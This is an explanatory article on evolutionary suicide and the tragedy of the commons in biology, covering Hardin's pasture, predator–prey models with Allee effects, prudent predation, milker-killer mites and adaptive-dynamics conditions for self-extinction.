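# Evolutionary suicide and the tragedy of the commons in biological populations

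## What is a tragedy of the commons in biology, and what is evolutionary suicide?

Evolutionary suicide is adaptation by natural selection that makes a viable population unable to persist. Biologists usually explain it through the tragedy of the commons, an argument about shared pasture in which each herder gains by grazing more animals, all the herders share the damage, and together they ruin the land. In a biological population, the process requires only that individuals that take more leave more offspring than their neighbours, and that the offspring inherit the habit. The individuals don't need to weigh gains and losses as herders do. Researchers have applied the idea to viruses, cooperating microbes, insect colonies and forests, with outcomes ranging from a modest loss of output to the death of the whole population.

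### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. The extra grazing leaves less grass for everyone, so that herder bears only a fraction of the total loss of −1. Every herder therefore gains by adding an animal, and then another.

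Hardin left the size of the fraction open. In an invented example, ten herders share the pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 1.5 of damage, which the ten bear equally at 0.15 each. The owner gains 0.85, the other nine lose 0.15 each, and the group as a whole loses 0.5. If all ten add an animal, each earns 1 and loses 1.5, so everyone ends up 0.5 worse off. A herder who abstains while the other nine add animals loses 1.35, which is worse than the 0.5 lost by joining them.

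The argument goes back to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who published it in 1833. In a later encyclopedia article, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin quoted Lloyd's question about why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted". Biologists later gave separate names to the outcome Lloyd described, in which the cattle were stunted but alive, and the ruin Hardin predicted for his herders.

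Hardin's remedies were private property and coercion that the users agree to. Human communities often find arrangements of this sort. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, points to Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that govern commons sustainably, and according to EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd*, Hardin later remarked that the title should have specified the "unmanaged" commons. Yeast cells and trees cannot negotiate such arrangements. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) asked how other organisms keep from destroying their shared resources if people need rules to protect theirs.

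### What natural selection rewards

Natural selection does not necessarily stop a species from wrecking its food supply, even though such a species looks badly adapted. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) contrasts Darwin's claim that selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself" with a 1932 warning from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane wrote that selection in a rare and scattered species improves organisms in their struggle with the environment, but that once the species becomes dense, its members start to compete with one another.

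Haldane's point follows because a heritable type spreads when its carriers leave more descendants than the carriers of other types living at the same time in the same surroundings, regardless of population size. Suppose that food is running out, and that the average greedy individual leaves 0.9 surviving offspring while the average frugal one leaves 0.7. Both types are declining, but the greedy share of the population rises with every generation.

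Theorists express this comparison as invasion fitness, the growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment set by the current population. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, write it as f(x′, x), where x is a trait of the residents, such as body size, and x′ is the mutant's value of that trait. If f is positive, the mutant can spread, and if it is negative, the mutant dies out. Residents whose numbers are steady only replace themselves, so f(x, x) = 0. A mutant that takes over becomes the new resident and alters the environment, and its growth rate falls to zero. Although each new type outcompetes the one before it, a long series of replacements can still leave the population smaller than it was.

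In many cases, no single quantity rises along the chain. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, follow one of three mating strategies. Territorial males do better than mate-guarders where mate-guarders are common, mate-guarders do better than sneakers where sneakers are common, and sneakers do better than territorial males where territorial males are common, so each strategy's success depends on which others are common. Even where selection maximises some quantity, the population may not survive. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a simple model in which selection raises both a population's growth rate and its average size. The faster growth also makes the population's size fluctuate more and more widely, until its low points come close to zero.

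### Three kinds of shared resource

Biologists adopted Hardin's phrase and broadened its meaning. Rankin and colleagues define a tragedy of the commons as any situation in which competition among individuals reduces a shared resource and so lowers the fitness of the whole group. They classify cases by the resource involved.

The resources most like the pasture are those that exist before anyone competes for them. For example, bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, can become so virulent that they destroy the bacteria they live on. Virulence here means the harm a parasite does to its host, which researchers usually measure as added host mortality.

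Other resources exist only because individuals make them. A public good is something useful that some individuals give up resources to produce and others can use without doing so. A cheater uses it without contributing its share. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* reproduces by forming a fruiting body, in which a stalk holds up the spores. The cells in the stalk do not become spores, so a lineage gains by supplying more than its share of spores and less than its share of stalk. Fruiting bodies built from several genetic lineages are less productive than those built from one.

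The remaining kind of resource is peace, which saves all individuals the cost of fighting or outgrowing each other. Any individual that escalates gains at the others' expense until they all have to escalate too. Trees competing for light are the standard example. Their competition leaves the sunlight intact but forces them to spend energy on height that they could have put into seeds.

One behaviour can involve more than one of these. Some bacteria release bacteriocins, toxins that kill susceptible members of their own species and leave immune clonemates unharmed. All of the bacteria would do better in a toxin-free environment, but widespread production destroys it. The toxin is also a public good among the immune cells, because a cell that makes none can benefit without using resources to produce it.

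Dionisio and Gordo (2006), in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma*, object to this broad use of the term because consuming a common resource and failing to contribute to a common good are not equivalent. They differ in what economists call rivalry, which is whether one user's consumption leaves less for the rest. The objection has some force when applied to extinction, since a population that has eaten all its food will die out, while one that has lost a public good may survive in a worse state. The broad usage has nonetheless become common in evolutionary biology, so one has to ask in each case whether the population could survive without what it is losing.

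### When competition is tragic, and how far it goes

In Rankin and colleagues' sense, competition is a tragedy only if it lowers the competitors' total output, even if one of them loses everything. For example, suppose two plants each catch 10 units of light energy, use 2 to build a stem and put 8 into seed, making 16 units of seed between them. If one grows taller by putting 4 units into its stem, and catches all 20 units of light, it makes 16 units of seed and its neighbour makes none. The total has not changed, so this is not a tragedy. But if the neighbour's line then grows equally tall, each plant catches 10 units again and uses 4 on its stem, so the pair makes only 12 units of seed, which is a tragedy.

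This arithmetic does not stop at 12. In a model by the ecologist Caroline Farrior, presented in University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants*, taller plants repeatedly invade shorter ones until the plants put all their resources into height and none of them reproduce. The result changes if each plant partly holds its own patch of ground. A tall plant then shades its own leaves as well as its neighbours', which halves the benefit of extra height. The plants stop evolving to be taller while they can still reproduce, though they make only a fraction of the seed they could have. The same page describes an experiment on root competition, in which Gersani and colleagues grew soybeans in shared or separate pots with equal resources per plant. The plants that shared a pot grew more fine roots and put less into seed. They were adjusting their growth within a single lifetime, so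 the experiment measures the seed lost to competition but not how far selection would increase that competition.

Real forests set seed, so the race for height must stop somewhere. Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, treat the vertical structure of the world's vegetation as the outcome of such arms races, even though it is inefficient for plant growth. Rankin and colleagues would call this a component tragedy, which lowers the fitness of the group but stops before the resource or the group is lost. In a collapsing tragedy, competition continues until the resource is gone, and the population goes extinct too if the resource was essential.

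A single trait can produce either outcome. Workers of the Cape honey bee may stop helping and lay eggs, and when too few workers remain, the colony collapses. In *Melipona* bees, more females become queens than would be best for the colony, but most become workers and the colony survives. Rankin and colleagues recommend measuring such a loss against the success of a group whose members all share the same interests. By that standard, component tragedies are probably very common.

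### Relatives and groups

The outcome depends heavily on who competes with whom. In a well-mixed population, every individual is equally likely to meet or compete with every other, so whatever one leaves uneaten goes to a random member of the population. Most real populations are more structured, and neighbours are often relatives. Relatedness, written r, is how much more alike interacting individuals are in the genes for a trait than random members of the population. It is 1 between members of a clone and 0 between individuals no more alike than expected by chance.

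When relatedness (r) is high, the food that one individual spares tends to feed others with the same genes for sparing it. Selection through such effects on relatives is called kin selection. Group selection describes the same population group by group, as a change in a trait's frequency that occurs because groups differ in survival or output, such as when restrained groups send out more offspring than greedy ones. Rankin and colleagues treat the two descriptions as mathematically interchangeable. They add that relatedness favours restraint when individuals interact locally with relatives but compete for resources with the population at large. If the relatives are also the main competitors, much of the benefit disappears. Selfishness can also be held down by policing, in which some members of a group remove the gain another member gets from selfish behaviour, as when worker insects eat eggs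 laid by other workers.

### Evolutionary suicide and other ways to die out

Where nothing restrains competition, selection can drive a population to extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a boundary in the range of possible traits, beyond which a population cannot persist. Near this boundary, mutants can arise that thrive while the current residents are plentiful but could not survive on their own. These mutants invade, replace the residents and then die out. Some authors call this process, evolutionary suicide, Darwinian extinction or self-extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière distinguish it from what they call evolutionary deterioration, in which selection gradually shrinks a population until an unlucky run of deaths or a bad season wipes it out.

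Evolutionary suicide overlaps with the collapsing tragedy, but the two are not identical. A bee colony can collapse while the species survives, and Parvinen and Dieckmann built models in which selection destroys a population even though no type's advantage depends on how common it is.

Many models of evolutionary suicide include an Allee effect, named after the ecologist W. C. Allee, in which growth per individual falls at low density. Animals at low density may fail to find mates, or each may face a greater risk from predators. When the effect is strong, a population below a critical density dies out. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports a measured case in *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes*, a bacterium that makes its surroundings more alkaline and grows better when they are. If there are too few cells, they cannot raise the pH enough, and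 the culture fails. Because of such a threshold, a population can collapse suddenly after a long, slight decline.

Evolutionary suicide requires no outside change, whereas most explanations of extinction involve one, such as a change in climate or the arrival of a new predator, to which the species could not adapt in time. In principle, one can test for evolutionary suicide by holding the surroundings constant and asking whether the population would have lasted with its earlier traits.

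A population can also poison itself without evolving. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1% glucose. The cells multiplied and released organic acids, which lowered the pH from neutral to about 4, a level they cannot survive. After 24 hours, the researchers found no living cells. A strong enough buffer, which resists changes in pH, saved the culture. Moderate doses of an antibiotic also saved it, because fewer cells made less acid. With a buffer of intermediate strength, dense cultures died and sparse ones lived, the reverse of an Allee effect. The researchers then tested the strains that changed pH most strongly among 119 soil isolates. Five of the 21 strains they classified died with little buffer and grew with more.

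No new type had to arise and spread for these cultures to die, so this was ecological suicide, not evolutionary suicide. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that burning glucose fast benefits the individual cell even when it kills the population. If so, past selection would have favored the trait that killed these cultures. They did not compete fast-burning cells against slower ones, which would be a first test of this idea.

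Rankin and colleagues surveyed the situations in which biologists had invoked the tragedy of the commons, from malaria parasites to sea slugs. Most of the entries in their table are component tragedies or conflicts that some mechanism had prevented from becoming tragic. Only two are collapses, one in microbes and one a theoretical prediction for fish. The table may undercount collapses, because a population that has destroyed itself is no longer there to study, and the species alive today may be the ones whose ancestors happened to have safeguards against the most common cheaters. Rankin and colleagues therefore left open how often populations resolve these conflicts and how often the conflicts destroy them.

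## Does selection favour predators that spare their prey?

In a well-mixed population, selection favours the predators that catch prey fastest, even though this makes the predator population smaller. Selection can favour restraint where predators live in partly separate places, so that their own offspring eat the prey they spared. Biologists have argued since the 1960s about how often this condition occurs in nature. The most direct experiments, on plant-dwelling mites, have produced mixed results.

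### A predator and its prey

Let R be the number of prey and N the number of predators. Without predators, the prey grow at the rate rR(1 − R/K), where K is the largest number the habitat can support. Each predator catches prey at the rate aR, where a is its attack rate, turns each catch into e new predators, and dies at the rate m. The two populations then change as follows:

dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K) − aRN

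dN/dt = N(eaR − m)

Predator numbers hold steady when births match deaths, which happens at a prey level of R* = m/(ea). Setting prey growth equal to the catch then gives the number of predators, N* = (r/a)(1 − R*/K).

Suppose a mutant with attack rate a′ appears among these residents. The residents hold the prey at R*, so the mutant's invasion fitness is ea′R* − m = m(a′/a − 1), which is positive whenever a′ > a. Such a mutant's descendants multiply and reduce the prey to a level at which the old residents catch too little to replace themselves. A more restrained mutant cannot reverse the change, because its invasion fitness is negative. Invasion fitness does not depend on how many predators the habitat will support afterwards.

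With r = 1, K = 100, e = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the outcomes are:

| Attack rate a | Prey left, R* | Predators, N* | Prey caught per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | about 1 | about 2 |

An attack rate of 0.04 supports the most predators because it keeps the prey at half of K, where their population grows fastest. Prudent predators, which take less prey than they could and so keep the prey population productive, would stay at that rate. Selection instead keeps raising the attack rate beyond it. Predators become scarcer, roughly in proportion to 1/a, but N* never reaches zero and the equilibrium remains stable. This is a component tragedy, although predators this scarce could still die out by chance.

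### Prey with a critical density

The outcome changes if the prey have a strong Allee effect. Multiplying their growth by (R/A − 1) makes it negative below a critical density A, here set at 10. The predator equation doesn't change, so R* stays the same and the greedier mutant still invades.

The stability of the equilibrium changes. Growth per head of prey now peaks at (A + K)/2, which is 55. If there are more than 55 prey and a few die, the survivors each reproduce faster and make up the loss. Below 55, the survivors reproduce more slowly, and a small loss leads to a larger one. The equilibrium therefore becomes unstable once R* falls below 55, which happens at an attack rate of about 0.036. Just above that rate, the two species can persist in cycles. At 0.04, the rate that supported the most predators in the first version, any disturbance sets off swings that widen until the prey fall below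 10. The prey then die out and the predators starve.

Van Voorn, Hemerik and colleagues (2007) studied collapses of this kind in *Heteroclinic orbits indicate overexploitation in predator prey systems*. In two published models with a strong Allee effect in the prey, they traced the boundary beyond which the arrival of predators destroys the whole system. They varied the models' parameters but did not let the predators evolve. According to the invasion calculation, selection raises the attack rate towards this boundary and does not stop there, resulting in evolutionary suicide.

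Predator numbers would give little warning of a collapse. In the version with A = 10, they peak at about 63 when a is near 0.029 and are still about 56 at the threshold of instability. *How predator functional responses and Allee effects in prey affect the paradox* (2007), which classifies a wide range of such models, also reports abrupt collapses with no fluctuations beforehand.

Predators and prey often coexist for a very long time, and Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, argue that luck is a poor explanation. In simple models, coexistence depends on eaK/m, the ratio of what a predator gains when its prey are undepleted to what it needs to survive. Predators starve unless this ratio exceeds 1, and many models also set a tight upper limit. In the example with a critical density, the limit for a stable equilibrium is about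 1.8. Animals differ so much in how they hunt, hide and defend themselves that the ratio should vary across species by much more than a factor of 100 unless something adjusts it. Either something holds attack rates down, or the simple models leave out something that protects the prey.

### The dispute over restraint

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals keep their own numbers below the level at which they would exhaust their food. He thought that animals gauge crowding through territories, dominance hierarchies and communal displays, and that some respond by breeding less or not at all. He attributed these habits to group selection, arguing that groups without them would have exhausted their food and disappeared.

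John Maynard Smith replied in 1964 with a model of mice living in haystacks. A single fertilised female settles each haystack, and her descendants breed there for some generations. The mice then scatter, mate and settle new haystacks. When timid and aggressive mice share a haystack, the aggressive ones take over, so timidity survives only in haystacks that started with no aggressive mice. It spreads only if those haystacks send out many more colonists than the others and the two types seldom mix.

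George Williams argued in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that a habit that benefits the group may exist because it benefits the individual, and that biologists should prefer this explanation where it is sufficient. For instance, a bird that skips breeding in a crowded year may be saving its strength for a better one. Williams also thought selection among groups would usually be weak, because groups die out and replace each other much more slowly than individuals do.

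The ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin, who introduced the prudent predator, based the idea on measurements of energy. As Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg recount, energy appeared to pass up natural food chains almost as efficiently as experimenters could manage at best when harvesting grazers in the laboratory. Wild predators seemed to crop their prey about as well as a manager aiming for the highest yield. Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected that this would require prudence to evolve by group selection, which they considered unlikely. The match in efficiencies was also weak evidence, because it does not show which traits of predator or prey produced it.

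Michael Gilpin addressed this objection with a model in 1975. His predators lived in many local populations, and a small increase in greed could cause a local population to collapse. Groups of greedy predators therefore die out quickly, which removes part of the reason for thinking that group selection is weak. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg describe Gilpin's model as the first in a series of spatial models in which the attack rate evolves to a level that lets predator and prey persist. Given those results and the equivalence of kin and group selection, they consider the old reasons for dismissing prudence untenable. The results do not establish which populations have the structure that these models assume.

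### Milkers and killers

A predator can also spare prey by leaving. Van Baalen and Sabelis (1995) analysed this form of restraint in *The milker-killer dilemma in spatially structured predator-prey interactions*. "Killers" stay on a patch until the prey are gone, while "milkers" start to leave when prey still remain, which slows the killing and gives the prey time to breed.

In an invented example, one predator lands on a leaf with 50 prey, which multiply at a rate of 0.2 a day. Each predator eats 4 prey a day, and the predators multiply at 0.3 a day. If no predators leave until the prey run out, the prey last about 8 days and 11 predators then set off for new leaves. If the predators are milkers that leave at a rate of 0.1 a day throughout, the prey last 12.5 days. About 6 predators leave before the prey run out and 12 more leave at the end, so the milkers produce 18 colonists instead of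 11.

The advantage disappears if a killer lands on the milkers' leaf, because its offspring eat the prey that departing milkers leave behind. Milkers can therefore persist only where such invasions are rare.

Pels, de Roos and Sabelis (2002), in *Evolutionary dynamics of prey exploitation in a metapopulation of predators*, simulated this competition across many patches, with predators reaching patches by chance. They let one of three traits evolve at a time. When the trait was the rate of eating or the rate of leaving, the system persisted, and the winning predators did not have the fastest local growth. When it was the efficiency of converting prey into offspring, predators and prey always went extinct in every patch. Pels and colleagues concluded that prudence can evolve only if something else limits conversion efficiency, and that selection is more likely to produce it through earlier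 departure than through slower eating.

### Predatory mites

The milker-killer model grew out of work on *Phytoseiulus persimilis*, a predatory mite that eats the two-spotted spider mite. The predators often wipe out a local colony of spider mites, then drift away on the wind and cannot return.

In 1999, Pels and Sabelis compared two lines of this predator from Sicily, each descended from a single female. The coastal line left when the prey were nearly or completely gone, and the inland line left long before. This fitted the theory, since the inland population was isolated and the coastal one exchanged migrants with others. But Pels and Sabelis picked the two most extreme lines they found and did not repeat their measurements on the others.

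In *Prey exploitation and dispersal strategies vary among natural populations*, Revynthi, Egas and colleagues (2018) looked for the same pattern in 11 populations from Turkey and Sicily. They put one female at a time on an infested rose leaf in a small wind tunnel and counted predators and adult prey every day until both were gone. The strains differed in how early they left, but all began leaving shortly before the prey ran out, and none matched either extreme. Contrary to the model, leaving earlier neither prolonged the life of the prey colony nor increased the number of predators it produced. All 11 sites were coastal, and the team found no predators inland, so the survey provides little evidence about isolated populations, where milkers should do best.

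Selective breeding gave a clearer result. Revynthi, Verkleij and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial selection for timing of dispersal in predatory mites*, mixed the 11 strains and bred from the mixture for six rounds. In each round, they bred one line from the first 20 to 25 mites to leave each tunnel and another from the last 20 to 25. They then released single females from both lines on infested leaves, eight leaves per line. The prey survived longer with the early-leaving line, and the number of adult prey rose after about two weeks. The early leavers also produced more migrants in total, as the theory predicts.

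The timing of departure is thus partly heritable, and milkers outproduce killers when each has a leaf to itself. For logistical reasons, Revynthi and colleagues had only one line of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance differences between the founding mites. More importantly for the dispute, they chose the parents themselves and never put the two lines on the same leaf, so they did not test whether milkers can withstand killers.

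In the field, predators seem to usually leave late. Sabelis, Janssen and colleagues (2005), in *Global Persistence Despite Local Extinction in Acarine Predator-Prey Systems*, suggest that catastrophes often destroy local mite populations whatever the predators do. If so, a predator's offspring are unlikely to eat the prey it spares, and selection favours fast exploitation.

Predators and prey can still persist across a region in this situation without restraint by the predators, because prey colonise new plants while predators are destroying prey elsewhere. Their survival may depend on limited movement, however. In laboratory experiments that Revynthi and colleagues describe, both mites died out everywhere when they could walk freely between patches, and persisted only when barriers severely restricted walking.

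### Greedy lineages on a grid

Spatial structure can favour restraint even without clearly bounded patches. Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam (2002), in *Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution*, simulated a grid of cells that were each empty, occupied by prey, or occupied by prey and a predator. Prey bred into neighbouring empty cells. Predators spread into neighbouring prey cells with a probability that their offspring inherited, with occasional small mutations. With a fixed probability, a predator and its prey disappeared together, leaving the cell empty. The paper mostly presents these rules as a model of pathogens spreading among hosts.

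In a well-mixed version of the model, the fastest-spreading predator type always wins. On the grid, the predators' probability of spreading settled at an intermediate value, 0.57 in one simulation, and stayed below the level at which they exterminate their prey. Faster-spreading strains repeatedly arose and died out.

Rauch and colleagues followed the descendants of individual mutants and found that the faster a mutant spread, the more offspring it left at first. Greedy lineages began to shrink after about 30 generations on average, because they had emptied the cells around them and their later members were born with few prey nearby. Even so, for nearly 200 generations they had more descendants than the restrained type that eventually won. Counting offspring for only a few generations would therefore have suggested that the greedy type was winning.

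Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, extended the idea to an extreme form of restraint, a built-in tendency to die. On a similar grid, they introduced single consumers able to evolve a limited lifespan into populations that lacked this ability. The newcomers took over in roughly 1 in 40 to 1 in 80 trials, depending on the settings. In several million trials of the reverse experiment, consumers with no built-in death never took over. Limited lifespans did not evolve when offspring could travel far compared with the size of the grid, which made the population effectively well mixed, or when food was abundant enough to support the fastest consumption the model allowed.

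Researchers disagree about what to call this process. Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"*, reviewed the spatial models and argued that neither kin selection nor group selection can describe how exploitation stays limited in them. They propose measuring fitness over many generations and treating the local environment as something offspring inherit. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg cite similar models in support of prudence, but hold that kin-selection and group-selection methods agree wherever both apply. On a grid, clusters of predators have no clear boundaries, so it is hard to define the groups. Both sides accept the simulation results and attribute them to the local extinction of greedy types.

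### Predators with many kinds of prey

Most of these models have only one predator and one prey species, and they predict that local populations will boom and crash across the landscape. Ecologists have seen such cycles in closely linked pairs of species, but too rarely for the cycles to explain coexistence in general. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg therefore modelled a food web in which each consumer eats several species. They added randomly generated species one at a time until extinctions balanced arrivals, at about 260 resource species and 147 consumers. Each new consumer inherited the general level of its attack rates, with mutation, from an existing consumer.

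Attack rates converged on the same level even when their starting values differed by a factor of 100. The equivalent of the ratio eaK/m, summed over all of a new consumer's foods, averaged about 17. This is weak prudence compared with the narrow limits of two-species models, but the ratio did stop rising.

Aggressive consumers entered the food web easily and then exterminated their best prey. Poorer prey sustained them for a while, keeping their numbers high enough to eliminate the better prey. Once the better prey were gone, a high attack rate no longer brought faster growth, and the aggressive consumers tended to lose to competitors. Their decline came well after the prey extinctions, often when a later change in the community triggered it. Mutation also helps set the level at which the attack rate settles, because the model assumes that only about 20% of mutations raise it.

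The paper links the mechanism to several field patterns, including unexplained declines of invasive species and the feeding rates of open-water animals across 15 orders of magnitude in body mass. The feeding rates fit the model's prediction, but comparing species does not show that selection acts against greedy individuals.

### Prudence without restraint

A predator can leave its prey productive without giving anything up. Suppose that 20 animals in a herd of 100 are too old or sick to survive until the next breeding season. If predators take 15 of those, 80 animals still breed. If they take 15 at random, about 12 of them are healthy, and only about 68 animals breed. Weak animals are also the easiest to catch, so predators can appear to be managing the herd when they are only taking the easiest prey. Slobodkin himself later argued that prudent predation does not require group selection.

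This explanation accounts better for which prey predators take than for how many. Selection favours a mutant that can catch both healthy and weak adults, for the same reason that it favours a higher attack rate in the equations. According to Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, models that divide prey into ages or stages reduce the problem of overexploitation but do not appear to remove it.

Prey may also evolve better defences. In a model by William Schaffer and Michael Rosenzweig, the two species can settle into lasting coexistence if the prey evolve faster than the predators. One argument that prey should evolve faster is that losing a chase kills the prey but only deprives the predator of a meal. But studies of food webs and evolutionary family trees suggest that the traits that determine who eats whom tend to evolve more slowly in the prey.

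Physical limits are another possibility, since an animal can run, digest and search only so fast. Many models of evolving predators include such a limit or a penalty for higher attack rates, because without one the attack rate rises until the prey are gone. But a physical limit saves the prey only if it keeps the attack rate below the level at which they collapse, and nothing in the predator's physiology guarantees that. To distinguish a limit from restraint, researchers would have to find or breed predators that take more prey and count their descendants, first over one generation and then over many. If these predators leave fewer offspring than the others from the start, the others were not showing restraint.

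## How can adaptation drive a population extinct?

In both versions of the predator–prey model, selection kept raising the attack rate, but only the version in which the prey had a critical density ended in extinction. This fits the general result that a population usually evolves to extinction only if a change in a trait would make its numbers drop abruptly to zero from well above it. If the numbers would fall gradually instead, selection near the point of extinction normally pushes the trait back.

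### Following a trait through successive invasions

Theorists usually analyse such changes with adaptive dynamics, a method that follows a trait through a series of invasions. The size of a resident population with trait value x settles before a rare mutant with a different value, x′, appears. If the mutant's invasion fitness, f(x′, x), is positive and the mutation is small, the mutant normally replaces the residents. The population then settles at whatever size the new type can support, and the next mutant faces these new conditions.

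When mutations are small, the direction of evolution depends on the selection gradient, g(x), which is the slope of f as x′ moves away from x. A positive gradient favours larger trait values and a negative one favours smaller values. Dieckmann and Ferrière give the resulting rate of change as:

dx/dt = ½μσ²N*(x)g(x)

Here μ is the probability that an offspring is a mutant, σ² is the variance of the mutational steps, and N*(x) is the equilibrium population size. Evolution can stop where g(x) = 0. Population size enters the equation only as a factor that controls the speed of evolution, because a larger population produces more mutants. No term reverses the direction of evolution when N* is falling. If the range of viable traits has an edge, the population may therefore reach that edge before it reaches a point where evolution stops.

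### Why a gradual decline protects a population

Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, worked out when adaptation can drive a population extinct. In a model of linked local populations, they and Dieckmann had already found that evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt transition to extinction. The 2001 paper extended this result to a wide class of models, according to Boldin and Kisdi (2016) in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*.

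Dieckmann and Ferrière show why with a short calculation. Suppose N* falls smoothly to zero as x falls to a critical value, x_c. Near that value, a mutant's growth rate per head can be written as r[(x′ − x_c) − N/K], where r and K are positive constants. The residents' own growth rate must be zero, so N* = K(x − x_c). Substituting this into the mutant's growth rate gives f(x′, x) = r(x′ − x), which is positive only for mutants with a larger trait value than the residents. Selection therefore moves the population away from x_c.

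For instance, with r = 1, K = 1,000 and x_c = 0, a resident population at x = 0.1 has 100 individuals. A mutant at 0.15 grows at a rate of 0.05, and a mutant at 0.05 declines at the same rate. A mutant at −0.01, just beyond the edge, would decline even in an empty habitat. Close to a gradual edge the habitat is almost empty, so a type that cannot grow in an empty habitat cannot invade. At an abrupt edge the residents are still numerous, and a mutant may do well in the conditions they maintain, but it destroys those conditions as it replaces the residents.

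Those conditions must also depend on what the residents do, not only on how many there are. If a mutant's growth depended only on its own trait and on population density, a type that cannot persist would decline at every density, including the one at which the residents have settled, so it could not invade. Gyllenberg and Parvinen found that suicide requires the mutant's fitness to depend explicitly on the residents' trait. They also showed that suicide cannot occur in a standard class of age-structured models, in which birth and death rates depend on age and total population size.

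Even if a population would collapse abruptly beyond some trait value, evolutionary suicide occurs only if selection drives the trait past that value and the population has no lower density at which it can settle. Dieckmann and Ferrière compare two models of body size in which larger animals win contests but leave fewer young. In both, selection favours larger bodies until the population's equilibrium disappears. In Gyllenberg and Parvinen's version, births also fall at low density, and the population dies out. In a version by Fabio Dercole and colleagues, the population drops to a second, sparser equilibrium. Contests matter less there, so selection can favour smaller bodies again, but the smaller population is more likely to die out by chance.

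### Prey that forage too little

The earliest model of evolutionary suicide, published by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams in 1994, concerns prey that evolve to be cautious. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, restate it as follows, where n is the density of prey and c is the effort they put into foraging:

dn/dt = n[B(c) − d − δn − cβP/(1 + cβhn)]

B(c) = ρc/(1 + ρbc)

Prey that forage more have a higher birth rate, B, with diminishing returns controlled by ρ and b. Deaths from causes other than predation occur at the rate d + δn. The last term is predation, where P is the density of predators and β measures how easily they catch prey. P stays constant because the predators live on other food. Each catch occupies a predator for a time h, so only a fraction 1/(1 + cβhn) of the predators are searching at any moment. Each prey individual is fairly safe when prey are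 plentiful, because most predators are busy eating, but is at greater risk when prey are scarce and most predators are hunting. This produces an Allee effect.

A rare mutant with effort c′ has the invasion fitness:

f(c′, c) = B(c′) − d − δn − c′βP/(1 + cβhn)

The residents' effort, c, appears in the last term because their behaviour determines how many predators are busy. A mutant that hides more gets the full benefit, while all the prey share the harm from hungrier predators.

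With d = 0.1, δ = 0.25, P = 0.5 and the other constants set to 1, the population changes like this as effort falls:

| Foraging effort, c | Prey density | Critical density | Predators searching | Deaths from predators, per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.85 | 0.70 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 0.74 | 18% | 0.27 |
| about 2.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 30% | 0.35 |

In a population with an effort of 3, a mutant with an effort of 2.9 loses about 0.0064 in births but avoids about 0.0090 in deaths, so it spreads. Each replacement lowers prey density and leaves more predators searching. Once effort has fallen to 2.33, each animal is more likely to be eaten than its bolder ancestors were. Selection for hiding is also stronger, with a gradient about three times as steep as at an effort of 4.

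At about 2.33, the stable density and the critical density meet in a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Below this value, deaths exceed births at every density. The next slightly more cautious mutant still invades, because the residents are keeping many predators busy, and then the whole population crashes. Bolder mutants can't rescue the population once it is very sparse, because at this predator density a few prey in an empty habitat decline whatever their effort. Even the best effort, about 0.41, gives a growth rate of −0.014.

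Whether the prey evolve to extinction depends on the model's parameters and birth function. If predators need no time to handle their catch (h = 0), there is no Allee effect and no suicide. With P = 0.45 instead of 0.5, prey that start with a high effort still evolve to extinction, but those that start between about 0.33 and 0.67 can persist and settle at a stable effort. In a version where the birth rate levels off more slowly, the fold exists, but selection moves the prey's effort away from it. Vitale and Kisdi also prove that evolution towards *more* foraging can never cause suicide in this model, whatever the shape of the birth function.

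### When the predator depends on its prey

The suicide requires predators that stay common while their prey become rare. Suppose instead that they eat nothing else, turning each catch into α new predators and dying at the rate μ. Their numbers then hold steady only when:

n = μ/[cβ(α − μh)]

The prey density on the right rises as effort falls, because predators need more prey when individual prey are harder to find. Increasing caution now starves the predators and leaves the prey more numerous. The fold disappears, so evolutionary suicide can no longer happen by this route. Prey that have an Allee effect for another reason, such as difficulty finding mates, can still evolve to extinction under a specialist predator.

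Many predators lie between these extremes. Vitale and Kisdi modelled predators that also ate a second prey species, and varied how much the predators gained from eating the evolving one. In one example, suicide occurred only if the predators gained very little. If they gained more, they became so numerous that the evolving prey could not persist at any level of effort. In another example, suicide occurred over a wide range of gains.

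The second prey species can also make suicide possible where it was not before. In some cases, the evolving prey at first supports so many predators that the other prey cannot establish itself. As the evolving prey becomes more cautious, the predators become scarcer and the other prey invades. The newcomer then supports the predators on its own, and continuing selection for caution drives the original prey extinct. Vitale and Kisdi call this indirect evolutionary suicide, and a study of only the original prey and its predator would miss the risk.

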